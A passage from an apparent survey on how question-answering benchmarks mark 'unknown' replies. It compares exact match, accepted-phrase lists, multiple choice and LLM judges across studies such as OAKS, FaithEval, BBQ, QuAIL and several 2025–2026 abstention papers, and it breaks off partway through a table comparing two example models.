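Newer work on fiction also takes into account how far the reader has read. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), which tests memory systems for novelists, each of the 576 public questions is tied to a checkpoint in a book. One asks why a character does not know her birth parents "by the opening chapters". *ArcANE* (2026) asks models to speak as a character at a given chapter. It hides later stages of the character's development and limits the retrieved passages to those from the story so far. Both tie each question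 to one position in the book, while OAKS repeats the same question at every position, so it can show whether a model stops answering "unknown" at the right moment.

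## Different wordings of the same "unknown"

Suppose a reader finishes chapter one and is asked who cut the ropes. The reader could reply "Unknown", "N/A", "not revealed yet" or "cannot be determined". These mean much the same, and a human examiner would hardly mark them differently. But if the gold answer is "Unknown", exact match gives credit only for the first.

The usual clean-up doesn't help, because it only evens out capitals, punctuation and articles, and these replies use different words. Word-overlap F1 doesn't help either. "The answer is unknown" scores 0.5, because one of the three words left after clean-up matches "Unknown", and the other three replies score 0 because they share no words with it.

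Ordinary answers also come in many wordings, but this affects scores less. "The force of gravity" shares a word with "gravity", and a model that words one answer differently from the annotator may match the annotator on the next. An NA answer is the same every time, so a model that habitually writes "N/A" loses the mark on every unanswerable question, which would be nearly half the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test set. A benchmark with free-text replies therefore needs an equivalence rule that specifies which replies count as the same NA answer.

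### When "0" counts as "Unknown"

In OAKS-BABI, the half of OAKS with synthetic facts and free-text replies, the prompt tells models to reply "Unknown" if the text does not contain the answer, and otherwise to answer in one or two words. Kim and colleagues mark replies by exact match, with some exceptions. For counting questions, they accept words as well as digits, such as "twice" for 2. Before the relevant information appears, they accept "0" as well as "Unknown" for counting questions, and "Same" as well as "Unknown" for comparison questions. The prompt also tells models to reply "Same" whenever two compared values are equal, so "Same" can be the correct answer later in the text.

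The exceptions apply to about 770 of the dataset's 1,224 questions. Counting questions ("How many times has Sandra moved?") make up 28% of the dataset, and comparison questions ("Who dropped more objects, Sandra or Mary?") make up 35%. The rest ask about a current state ("Where is Daniel?") or combine several facts ("Who most recently traveled directly from office to kitchen?"). For those, only "Unknown" is accepted until the information appears.

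Kim and colleagues justify the exceptions on the practical ground that free-text replies are ambiguous. That is a good reason for accepting "twice" as well as 2, but a weaker one for accepting "0", which is not another way of writing "Unknown". Someone who answers "0" is claiming that Sandra hasn't moved, which could be false and which "Unknown" doesn't imply. The two replies are equally good only under some assumption about what it means when a text doesn't mention something.

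### Closed-world and open-world readings

Logicians and database designers name two assumptions about what a text leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the text does not state is false. People read railway timetables this way. If no 3.15 train is listed, they assume there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the text does not state is undetermined. A patient's file with nothing under "allergies" is best read this way, since the patient may have no allergies or nobody may have asked.

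If the text has not yet mentioned Sandra's movements, a closed-world reader answers "How many times has Sandra moved?" with "0", while an open-world reader answers "Unknown" because she could have moved without the text reporting it. Similarly, if the text has not yet mentioned anyone dropping an object, a closed-world reader says that Sandra and Mary have dropped the same number of objects, zero, and an open-world reader says "Unknown".

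The closed-world reading suits OAKS-BABI because Kim and colleagues produced the gold answers from the synthetic sentences alone, and those sentences describe everything that happens. A program goes through them, logs who did what and when, and works out each answer from the log.

The later gold answers make sense only on this reading. If the text has reported two moves by Sandra, the count from the log is 2, but an open-world reader could conclude only that she has moved at least twice. If the text has reported that Sandra dropped one object and hasn't mentioned Mary dropping any, "Sandra" is the right answer to the comparison only if Mary has dropped none. An open-world reader could never give an exact count for any of these characters, however much of the text they had read.

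By the standard the dataset applies everywhere else, "0" and "Same" are the correct answers in the opening chunks, and accepting "Unknown" requires an exception. Accepting both is still fair to the models because the prompt doesn't specify which assumption to make. Its instruction to write "Unknown" when the text lacks the answer could easily lead a careful model to give that open-world reply.

The closed-world argument also supports exceptions that OAKS-BABI does not have. One of its question templates asks who is holding a given object. Until the text mentions someone picking the object up, the closed-world answer is "nobody", and the same reasoning applies to the question about who last went from the office to the kitchen. Neither type of question is on the list of exceptions, so "nobody" gets no credit. The argument does not support answering "nowhere" to "Where is Daniel?", because Daniel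 has to be somewhere even if the text has not said where.

### Credit for default guesses

Accepting "0" and "Same" can also reward a model that hasn't checked the text. Suppose two models answer "0" in the first chunk. One has searched the text for Sandra's movements and found none. The other defaults to the lowest number because "how many" calls for a number. Both get the mark, though the second never detected that information was missing and might well name a room if the question were "Where is Sandra?"

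In comparison questions, "Same" is a better guess than "Unknown". For example, a question might ask, after each of eight chunks, whether Ada or the cook has dropped more objects. Ada drops a hammer in chunk 3, the cook drops a ladle in chunk 5, and nothing else falls. A system that always replied "Unknown" would be right only in chunks 1 and 2. One that always replied "Same" would be right in those two chunks and also in chunks 5 to 8, when each has dropped one object. In counting questions, "0" and "Unknown" score the same, because the counts are running totals and never return to zero.

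Dropping the exceptions and accepting only "Unknown" would be worse, because it would penalise models for a correct closed-world reading. It would be cleaner to say in the prompt that the text reports every relevant event, and to accept only "0" and "Same". Counting and comparison questions would then have no NA answers, which is close to the present situation.

That matters little to Kim and colleagues, who mainly want to know whether models keep up with changing facts. But evidence on whether models notice missing information has to come from the other 37% of OAKS-BABI, about 450 questions.

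### Prescribing one word

The simplest way to deal with the many wordings of "unknown" is to tell the model which one to use, as OAKS-BABI does. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on whether models stick to the text they are given, has a prompt that tells the model to answer "unknown" if the passage contains no information on the question. To make its 2,400 unanswerable questions, *FaithEval* used GPT-4o to rewrite passages from ten reading datasets so that they no longer supported the original answer. One passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove to work alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling and public transport are from 2015. The question is whether more commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009.

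These questions are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, includes them among its tests because lawyers often have to work from incomplete case materials. The required reply is "unknown".

Telling models to answer with a set word works only if they use it. Ming and colleagues marked the replies of 18 models twice, first accepting only "unknown" and then accepting a wider list of phrases. The wider list made almost no difference for the stronger models, with GPT-4o rising from 59.7% to 59.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 62.1% to 63.0%. But Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, rose from 7.4% to 25.3%, and on the passages taken from SQuAD it rose from 12.8% to 44.8%. The order of the models also changed. Mistral 7B was slightly behind Llama 3 8B when only "unknown" was accepted (29.0% against 30.1%), but well ahead with the wider list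 (39.5% against 30.8%). Unless the extra credit is itself a mistake, the stricter score measures both whether a model notices that the answer is missing and whether it remembers which word to write.

Mentioning a special reply in the prompt can also change how models answer ordinary questions. Ming and colleagues tested this with a similar instruction, to reply "conflict" if the documents contradict each other. On passages without contradictions, adding the instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. They did not run this test for "unknown", but that instruction probably has a similar effect on at least one model.

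A prescribed word can also be the correct answer to a question. If a ship's log lists a sailor's cause of death as "unknown", a model that copies the word from the log has found the answer, but a model that failed to find the entry would write the same word and get the same mark. Prescribing a word that is unlikely to appear in any text would help avoid this, though a model is also more likely to fail to use a strange code word.

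### Accepting a list of phrases

FaithEval's wider list has five entries: "unknown", "no answer", "no information", "unclear" and "not". Ming and colleagues chose them after looking at how models tended to phrase their replies. "Not" is a surprising choice because it also appears in many sentences that are not NA answers. Whether it causes scoring errors depends on how the program searches for it.

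According to the paper, a reply is correct if it "mentions" an accepted answer. The example code in the readme of Salesforce AI Research's *FaithEval* repository implements this check by converting the reply to lower case, replacing punctuation with spaces and deleting articles. It then tests whether any of the five phrases appears in the remaining text. It doesn't require a whole-word match, so "not" counts even inside a longer word.

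This gives the right result for "It has not been revealed yet" and "cannot be determined". It also gives credit for "Not in Paris", which makes a claim about where somebody is, and even for "Nottingham", "another sailor" and "a loose knot". Some plain NA answers fail. "N/A" fails because the code turns the slash into a space and deletes the "a" as an article, leaving an "n" that matches nothing on the list. "I do not know" passes, but "I don't know" fails because it doesn't contain the string "not".

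Accidental matches hardly affect the strong models' scores. GPT-4o gained only 0.2 points from the four extra phrases, so accidental matches cannot have added more than that. Phi-3-medium gained 17.9 points, and the scores alone do not show how many of those came from real NA answers and how many from an accidental match on "not". The same doubt applies to Mistral 7B's lead over Llama 3 8B.

Longer replies make accidental matches more likely. FaithEval's standard prompt asks for the exact answer, which keeps most replies short. Ming and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a brief answer followed by a step-by-step explanation, and the best score on the unanswerable questions rose from 63.0% to 71.8%. Such an explanation is likely to contain "not", and quite possibly "unknown". If the program searched the explanations too, accidental matches could account for some of the improvement.

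Every question in this part of FaithEval is unanswerable, so a false match can only give a model undeserved credit. In a benchmark that also has answerable questions, the same list could class a correct answer such as "He did not go ashore" as an NA answer, and the model would lose credit it deserved.

A narrower list makes the opposite error and misses some abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of whether models follow scoring rules stated in the prompt, compared LLM judges with a program that searches only the first sentence of a reply for ten phrases, including "I do not know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown". This program would not mistake "Not in Paris" or "Nottingham" for an NA answer, but it would miss "N/A", "cannot be determined", "It has not been revealed yet" and any abstention after the first sentence.

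Because of those omissions, the program missed many abstentions. In Moon's main experiment, 12.7% of the replies abstained with one of the phrases in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions that an LLM judge identified but the program did not. In three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were of this second kind, so the program counted almost none for those models.

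A benchmark maker could add "undetermined" and "does not say" to the list, and matching whole words would prevent the false match on "Nottingham". But each new phrase brings its own false matches ("The captain does not say goodbye"), and a list based on today's models will not include new phrases that next year's models use.

### Marking a letter instead of the words

OAKS-Novel uses multiple choice, so it doesn't need a list of accepted wordings. Kim and colleagues chose this format because a free-text answer about a novel can have many valid wordings, whereas the answers in OAKS-BABI are mostly a name, a place or a number. The model ends its reply with the letter of an option, and the program compares only that letter. The published examples word the NA option slightly differently from the default, but this doesn't affect the marking.

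The model still has to produce the letter in the expected place, and because some models did not follow the format, Kim and colleagues added a strict formatting instruction to the prompt. A more basic limitation is that every question lists the NA option, so the model only has to recognise it as the best of five or six options. Users do not ordinarily supply such a list, and a model that reliably picks "We cannot answer" from one may still invent an answer when it has to write its own. Kim and colleagues suspect that the limited choice of answers is one reason the average score was higher on the novels (57.5%) than on OAKS-BABI (39.4%).

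Even if the wording of the option can't affect the marking, it can affect the model, which may choose or avoid the word "unknown" for reasons unrelated to the text. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice test of social bias with 58,492 questions, varies the wording for this reason. In one item, two people aged 78 and 22 are running a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The short version of the text gives no clue, so the correct choice is the NA option. A model that relies on the stereotype will choose the 78-year-old.

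For each question, Parrish and colleagues drew the NA option at random from ten wordings. *DeCAP* (2025), which reuses them, lists all ten: "Unknown", "Undetermined", "Not known", "Not answerable", "Not enough info", "Not enough information", "Cannot answer", "Can't answer", "Cannot be determined" and "Can't be determined". FaithEval's code would give credit for seven of these as free-text replies, but not for "Undetermined", "Can't answer" or "Can't be determined".

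If the models had no preference among the wordings, each would account for about 10% of a model's NA choices. The actual shares ran from 4.9% to 15.5%. Parrish and colleagues regard these as roughly equal, which seems a little generous because the largest share is about three times the smallest, though no single wording dominated. All the models were from 2021 or earlier.

One model, RoBERTa-Base, chose the NA option unusually often, even when the text contained the answer. Varying the wording made it possible to rule out a preference for a particular word, such as "Unknown", because RoBERTa-Base spread its choices over the ten wordings in much the same proportions as the other models. Parrish and colleagues did not find the actual cause.

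Choosing the wording at random spreads any preference for particular phrases across the benchmark but doesn't remove it. Two models could still get different marks on the same question because one is less likely to choose "Undetermined". The ten phrases also aren't perfect synonyms, since "Not enough information" is about the text, while "Can't answer" could just as well be about the reader.

*Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (2024), which also used BBQ, counted refusals as the "unknown" option too. Some models had replied with a sentence beginning "As an AI language model" instead of choosing an option, and the researchers reasoned that a model that refuses has not made a biased choice. That is reasonable in a test of bias, but in a reading test the same rule would give full marks on every unanswerable question to a model that ignored the passage and refused to answer.

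### LLM judges

An LLM judge can recognise an NA answer without a list of expected wordings. Moon's study compares this approach directly with string rules. It used short trivia questions with no accompanying text, and the prompt told the models to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. Each grader sorted the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. To check the graders, Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how they had been graded. Claude independently labelled the same replies, and adjudication produced the final labels.

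On a random sample of 240 replies, the main judge, Qwen3 30B, agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed 95.4% of the time, and the program with the ten phrases, which also checked right answers by string matching, agreed 83.8% of the time. On the other 60 labelled replies, where the main judge and the program had disagreed, the judge's grade matched the label for 52 and the program's for six. Switching from the judge to the program reversed the outcome for two of the hypotheses that Moon had fixed in advance.

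These percentages cover all three grades, so they overstate the judges' advantage over the program on NA answers alone. In a separate comparison of which replies counted as abstentions, covering about 3,300 replies, the second judge agreed with the main judge on 97.5% and the program agreed with the main judge on 93.8%. This gap is much narrower, so some of the program's lower agreement across all three grades must have come from how it graded right and wrong answers.

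Every trivia question in the audit had an answer, so "I don't know" could only be an abstention, but in a reading test the gold answer may itself be "Unknown". A judge using Moon's three grades would have to decide whether the reply "Unknown" is a right answer or an abstention, since it could reasonably count as both. The judge's instructions would need to specify which grade to give. A weaker judge may do worse in any case, as the small Llama judge in AbstentionBench suggests.

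One run through OAKS-BABI produces about 78,000 replies, and sending each of them to a judge would also double the number of model calls. Applying exact match first and sending the judge only the replies that fail it would take fewer calls.

### Five replies marked five ways

The table applies these methods to five replies. Suppose the text so far has not mentioned any letters to Ada or where her brother is, and the gold answer is "Unknown" in both cases. The first four replies answer the question "How many letters has Ada received?" and the fifth answers "Where is Ada's brother?" The multiple-choice column assumes the model picks the option closest in meaning to the reply. The last column shows the marks a careful judge should give, not experimental results.

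| Reply | Exact match | OAKS-BABI's rule | FaithEval's list | Multiple choice by letter | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| "N/A" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "0" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on its instructions |
| "It has not been revealed yet" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| "Not in Paris" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

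Varying the wording of the NA option, as BBQ does, gives the same marks as the multiple-choice column. Moon's ten phrases give the same marks as exact match for all five replies, so a longer list helps little if it contains the wrong phrases.

"N/A" is harmless here, but it could mislead a judge elsewhere because it can mean "not applicable" as well as "not available". If the question asks for the name of Ada's spouse and the text says she never married, "not applicable" is a correct, substantive answer.

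Whether Ada has received no letters or an unknown number depends on whether the text can be trusted to mention every letter. The benchmark's makers have to decide this, so a better judge would not settle the case of "0". If the instructions don't specify it, the judge has to make its own assumption, which may vary from one question to the next.

"Not in Paris" raises a smaller difficulty. The text so far doesn't mention the brother, so the reply is made up. But if Ada had just received a letter from her brother complaining that he could not get to Paris, the same reply would be true and supported by the text, though it still wouldn't give his location. A judge given only the question and the gold answer cannot tell these two cases apart. It would also need the passage, which for a question late in a novel may be most of the book.

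## Reporting that the text is silent versus declining to answer

A reader who replies "The text does not say who cut the ropes" is giving an NA answer, which is a claim about the text. Its truth doesn't depend on the reader's confidence, and anyone with the same pages can check it. A reader who replies "I am not sure enough to say" is abstaining, which reports the reader's own doubt. That report can be sincere even if the culprit's name is on the previous page.

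A reader can give an NA answer with confidence. Someone who has read a short paragraph twice can be certain that it contains no date, though they may be wrong. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a study of how models detect missing information, makes a similar distinction between a model that cannot use its text correctly and a text that is insufficient.

A benchmark with a single "Unknown" option doesn't distinguish between reporting that the text is silent and declining to answer. "Unknown" is marked correct if the text lacks the answer, even when the model was merely unsure, and wrong if the text contains it, whether the model overlooked the answer or realised that it couldn't work it out. The OAKS-BABI prompt, for example, instructs the model to answer "Unknown" only when the text lacks the answer, and gives it no way to say it is unsure. An unsure model therefore has to guess or claim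 without good grounds that the text lacks the answer.

### Four readers

The table applies the distinction to Ada's voyage, in which the ship leaves Hull in chapter one and chapter nine names the cook as the culprit. It assumes that exact match accepts only "Unknown" as an NA answer and that the first three readers have to shorten their replies to that word.

| Reader | What the reader should reply | Gold answer | Mark for "Unknown" |
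|---|---|---|---|
| In chapter three, has checked every page and found no culprit | "The text does not say" | Unknown | Right |
| In chapter twelve, is asked where the ship sailed from, but no longer has chapter one | "The part I have does not say" | Hull | Wrong |
| In chapter ten, remembers that the culprit was the cook or the passenger, but not which | "I am not sure" | The cook | Wrong |
| In chapter seven, can infer that it was the cook | "The cook" | The cook or Unknown, depending on the annotator | Wrong or right |

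The second reader has searched as carefully as the first. If the question were what Ada paid for her tools, which no chapter mentions, the same reply on the same evidence would be right. The mark depends on pages that the reader cannot see. The same is true in OAKS for models whose context limit is too short for the whole novel. Such a model may not be able to detect that anything is missing, in which case it will report that the text does not say.

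For the third reader, "The text does not say" would be false, because chapter nine gives the answer. Guessing at random between the two suspects would earn the mark half the time, but admitting doubt would never earn it. If the same reader had been torn in chapter six, when the text had cleared everyone except these two, "The text does not say" would have been true. To choose the right reply, the reader has to work out whether the doubt comes from the book or from their own memory. In both chapters, "the cook or the passenger" would be more helpful than "Unknown", but it gets no marks under exact match.

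The fourth reader is the hardest to mark. Suppose chapter seven establishes that the culprit used the galley knife and that only the cook had a key to the galley. A reader may infer an answer as well as find it, so "the cook" seems right from chapter seven on. The OAKS rule of waiting for the last piece of evidence supports this answer, but Kim and colleagues don't specify how strong an inference has to be. A cautious annotator could object that somebody might have borrowed the key, and keep NA as the correct answer until chapter nine. A model that solved the mystery from the clues would then lose the mark in chapters seven and eight, as would a model that guessed.

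### How much a reader may infer: QuAIL

The multiple-choice benchmark QuAIL deals directly with this distinction. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test whether a system can decide when a confident guess is justified. It has about 15,000 questions on 800 texts of 300 to 350 words each, taken from fiction, political news, blogs and personal stories on the website Quora. Every question has four options, one of which is "not enough information to answer this question".

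The questions come in nine types. Three rely on the text alone and ask about facts, the order of events and the identity of characters. Five need general knowledge to make one option more likely than the others. They ask about causes, characters' beliefs, the qualities of people and things, what happens next and how long events last. Questions of the ninth type are unanswerable because the text doesn't contain the answer and general knowledge doesn't favour any option.

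In the sample story, three hunters kill a beast that has bitten one of them, Ranur, and their leader then shoots Ranur through the heart. The text doesn't state how quickly he died, but a reader is expected to choose "instantly" over "a month later" and "a year later". The question of what the others did with his body is supposed to be unanswerable. Its options are that they buried it, left it with the beast's corpse or burned it "to avoid spreading disease".

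That label is debatable. The leader asks whether the beast clawed or bit Ranur, and shoots only after hearing that it was a bite. A reader could reasonably conclude that bites are infectious and that the hunters would burn the body. A question's type also depends on its wrong options. "Instantly" is a safe choice when the other options are a month and a year, but it would be much less safe if one of them were "within a minute".

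Two volunteers answered a sample of 180 questions. Rogers and colleagues measured how well their choices agreed with the labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the unanswerable questions, alpha was 0.25 when all nine question types were mixed together and 0.83 when the volunteers saw only text-based and unanswerable questions.

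Rogers and colleagues suggest that the volunteers treated general-knowledge questions as unanswerable because they were unwilling to guess. That would explain the disagreement on those questions, but people who choose "not enough information" too readily ought to do well on unanswerable ones. The alpha of 0.25 on the unanswerable questions suggests that the volunteers sometimes guessed there too. They were told only to choose the option they thought correct, so they had to decide for themselves how much guessing was allowed. The sample probably contained only about 20 unanswerable questions, but agreement on such questions was also low, no better than chance, in a test with a harder set rewritten by a linguist.

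In a third condition, Rogers and colleagues used only general-knowledge questions and changed the last option from a claim about the text to an abstention, "Given these options, I would rather not guess". Compared with the mixed condition, alpha rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on characters' beliefs and from 0.76 to 0.86 on causes, but only from 0.32 to 0.37 on durations. The new wording may have helped, but the mix of questions changed at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

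BERT answered 54.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly and 55.9% of all questions. TriAN, which draws on a database of general knowledge, reached 65.0% on the unanswerable ones. The best score on these, 65.9%, came from a simple baseline that averages the numerical representations of the words in the text and question, then picks the option with the most similar average. It scored 22.1% overall, which is worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues suspect that averaging a long text produces something generic, which resembles the generic wording of "not enough information". A system can therefore score well on the unanswerable questions without detecting that the text lacks the answer. The models' scores also can't be compared with the human figures, which measure agreement rather than accuracy.

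### When no listed option is right

Choosing "none of the above" in a multiple-choice question makes a claim about the listed answers, much as "the text does not say" makes a claim about the text. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that language models, even one with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Performance fell by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, though by much less in mathematics (14.6%) than in business ethics (48.1%).

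Tempting wrong options can make models much less likely to choose "none of the above" when it is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three recent models designed to choose from a list, including one called Jev. The models chose a correct "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time when the wrong options were drawn at random. With the original wrong options, they chose it 79 to 88% of the time on general-knowledge questions from the dataset HotpotQA, but only 7 to 37% of the time on European Court of Human Rights cases.

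A model that picks a wrong option may not know the right answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ruled out this explanation. They took 1,118 mathematics questions, each with ten options, and recorded which questions a model answered correctly in all three attempts. They then removed the correct option and let the model choose from the remaining nine or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong answer.

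They also compared three instructions. One was only to maximise the expected score. Another added the sentence "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", and the third included "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". The table shows how often (in percent) each model still chose a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved.

| Model | "None correct", penalty 0.5 | "None correct", penalty 1 | "None correct", penalty 2 | Score only, penalty 1 | "If unsure", penalty 1 |
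|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 65.0 |

Changing the penalty changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, which isn't surprising. A model that detects that every option is wrong should abstain at any of these penalties. A model that is fairly confident in an option should choose it at any of them, because a correct answer earns 4 points, and even with the largest penalty, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of one third.

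The instruction mattered much more. Telling models to abstain if no choice was correct roughly halved the errors of GPT-5-mini and cut those of Gemini 3.0 Flash by more than two thirds, compared with the scoring rule alone. Telling them to abstain if unsure helped three models a little or moderately and made the other three worse. This fits the distinction between the two replies. A model that has worked out the right answer and can't find it in the list should be sure that the list is wrong, so only the instruction to abstain if no choice is correct applies.

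That instruction also reveals the trick, but models still chose wrong options. Even GPT-5, which Kim and Jung tested only with the most helpful instruction, chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. In a smaller set of questions from several subjects outside mathematics, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, though these questions also had fewer options.

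### When the extra option replaces right answers

An extra option can also lead models to miss questions they would otherwise get right. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false given some statements. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time although it was never correct. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the two datasets, from 61.9% to 23.2%.

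The same addition lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points on ordinary four-option questions. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4-nano answered only 50.6% of the questions in one four-option dataset correctly, and its accuracy there fell by just 0.4 points.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models imitate abstention without being truly uncertain. When they replaced the "Unknown" option with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. When they removed the option and asked again, the models got about 66% of the questions they had answered with "Unknown" right, compared with 50% for guessing.

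Neither result is conclusive. In a logic problem with the options "True", "False" and "Cerulean", it is sensible to read the odd word as a placeholder for "cannot be determined", and one model explained its choice that way. A model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest at even odds would also score about 66%, so the original doubt could have been largely real. The models' written reasoning is better evidence for the argument. A separate classifier judged that 40.6% of the reasoning that ended in "Unknown" had already reached the correct conclusion.

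Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer. The models gave the second reason 94.6 to 100% of the time. According to these explanations, the replies were false NA answers, not abstentions. A reader who fails to find a ten-step proof can easily conclude that there isn't one, and the models chose "Unknown" more often as the number of steps grew. The effect was weaker in larger models, at least within the Gemma family.

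Models vary widely in how often they choose an option worded as an abstention. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 questions about findings in Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models.

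Wilcox and colleagues class every abstention on a question with a correct option as false. Such an abstention could still be an accurate report of doubt, because the models had to answer without seeing the research papers. A model that lacks knowledge of the finding also can't detect its removal from the options. The small increase may therefore reflect gaps in knowledge of Arctic science as much as a failure to examine the options. Kim and Jung avoided this ambiguity by using only questions the model could already solve.

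Reading tests show the same trade-off between the two errors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used questions on long passages and removed the correct answers to two of every five questions. In one format, five questions shared a pooled list of options, and the prompt allowed "none" without listing it. In the other, each question had its own options, including "none of these". With the listed option, all 11 models invented fewer answers, but ten of them also abstained more often on answerable questions. Qwen3-8B answered 99.8% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled format and 45.7% with the listed option, but its abstention rate on answerable questions rose from zero to 18.9%. Pooling the options may explain part of the difference, but Eltahir and colleagues are right that an abstention rate means little without the format that produced it.

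### One reply or two

A benchmark could keep the two replies separate by offering both "not in the text" and "not sure" as options. Only the first would count as right or wrong. The distinction would also be useful outside a test. If the answer isn't in the text, the user should look elsewhere, but if the model is unsure, rereading the text or asking a stronger model may be enough.

The main objection is that models may not use the two replies consistently. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested this on 18 models with more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or reply "model uncertain" if the question had an answer the model couldn't reach.

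Models confused the two replies in both directions. One problem compares how fast Marissa and Ruiz make chocolates, without giving either speed, and the task is to find their combined output. Models often gave their own inability to find the missing numbers as the reason they couldn't answer. Another question is which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it frequently called the question vague.

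Models were usually worse at recognising their own limits than at recognising uncertainty in the data. On questions that require knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 out of 100 for "data uncertain" and 4.0 for "model uncertain". The second score also falls when a model confidently gives a wrong answer, so it measures overconfidence as well as confusion between the two replies. Some models did far better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.5 and 86.6 respectively on reasoning problems. On the same problems, training raised a small Qwen model's "model uncertain" score from 23.3 to 53.5 without lowering its accuracy. None of these questions came with a passage, so the models had no text to check for an answer.

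Poorly defined options can also make models look inconsistent. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) uses a medical test in which "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" are separate options. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose the first in 73.9% of the cases where that was the correct answer, but the second in only 8.6% of the cases where that was correct. The second option combines doubt with a claim that the question has no answer. It is also the gold answer to questions about an organ that doesn't exist, although "None of the above" is a reasonable reply to them. Jev's replies to these questions were split between the two options. The prompt didn't state that some questions might be unanswerable.

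Inconsistent use is only a limited objection to offering both "not in the text" and "not sure", because researchers can check how models use each reply. If a model writes "not in the text" about something the text does contain, the gold answer shows the mistake. Researchers can't check a single "not sure" this way, but they can ask the same questions again without that option and see how often the model is right, as Ling and colleagues did.

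A benchmark maker who doesn't trust the distinction can also count both replies as "Unknown" after the test. This would give roughly the same result as offering one reply, as long as having two doesn't change how often models answer. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same with two replies as with a general "I don't know". They also compared refusals for two models on one dataset, and the total hardly changed. A bare "Unknown" can't be separated into the two replies afterwards, because it doesn't show which one the model meant.

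## What always or never answering "unknown" scores

A program can reply "Unknown" to every question without reading the text. If the marking accepts that wording, the program's accuracy equals the share of questions whose gold answer is NA. This score is the always-NA baseline. A system that never gives the NA answer can't have an accuracy higher than the share of answerable questions, even if it answers all of those correctly.

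The table gives both figures for several of the tests described so far. The SQuAD 2.0 rows use the counts that Rajpurkar and colleagues published.

| Test | Questions with an NA gold answer | Always NA | Perfect, but never gives NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, training set | 43,498 of 130,319 | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0, development set | 5,945 of 11,873 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test set | 4,332 of 8,862 | 48.9% | 51.1% |
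| OAKS sample timeline for *Pride and Prejudice* | 3 of 19 chunks | 16% | 84% |
| LongMemEval | 30 of 500 | 6% | 94% |
| FaithEval, unanswerable part | 2,400 of 2,400 | 100% | 0% |

The same accuracy can therefore be good on one test and poor on another. On SQuAD 2.0, the best early system scored 66.3 F1, only 17.4 points more than a system that left every question unanswered. On the Austen timeline, a model that never answered NA could score 84%, more than the best published result on OAKS-Novel (76.7%), although a single illustrative timeline can't supply the baseline for the whole benchmark. Kim and colleagues report the score for random choice but not for always choosing NA, which anyone with the gold answers could calculate.

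Real models can score lower than they would by always abstaining. In the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, each question appears once with the correct option and once without it, so always choosing "I abstain from answering" would score 50%. Seven of the eight models scored less, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 45.8% and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra at 26.6%. The exception was ChatGPT Astra, which scored 54.1%.

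### Two models on the same 100 questions

Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. Model A attempts nearly everything, while model B often gives the NA answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Always NA | Perfect, but never gives NA |
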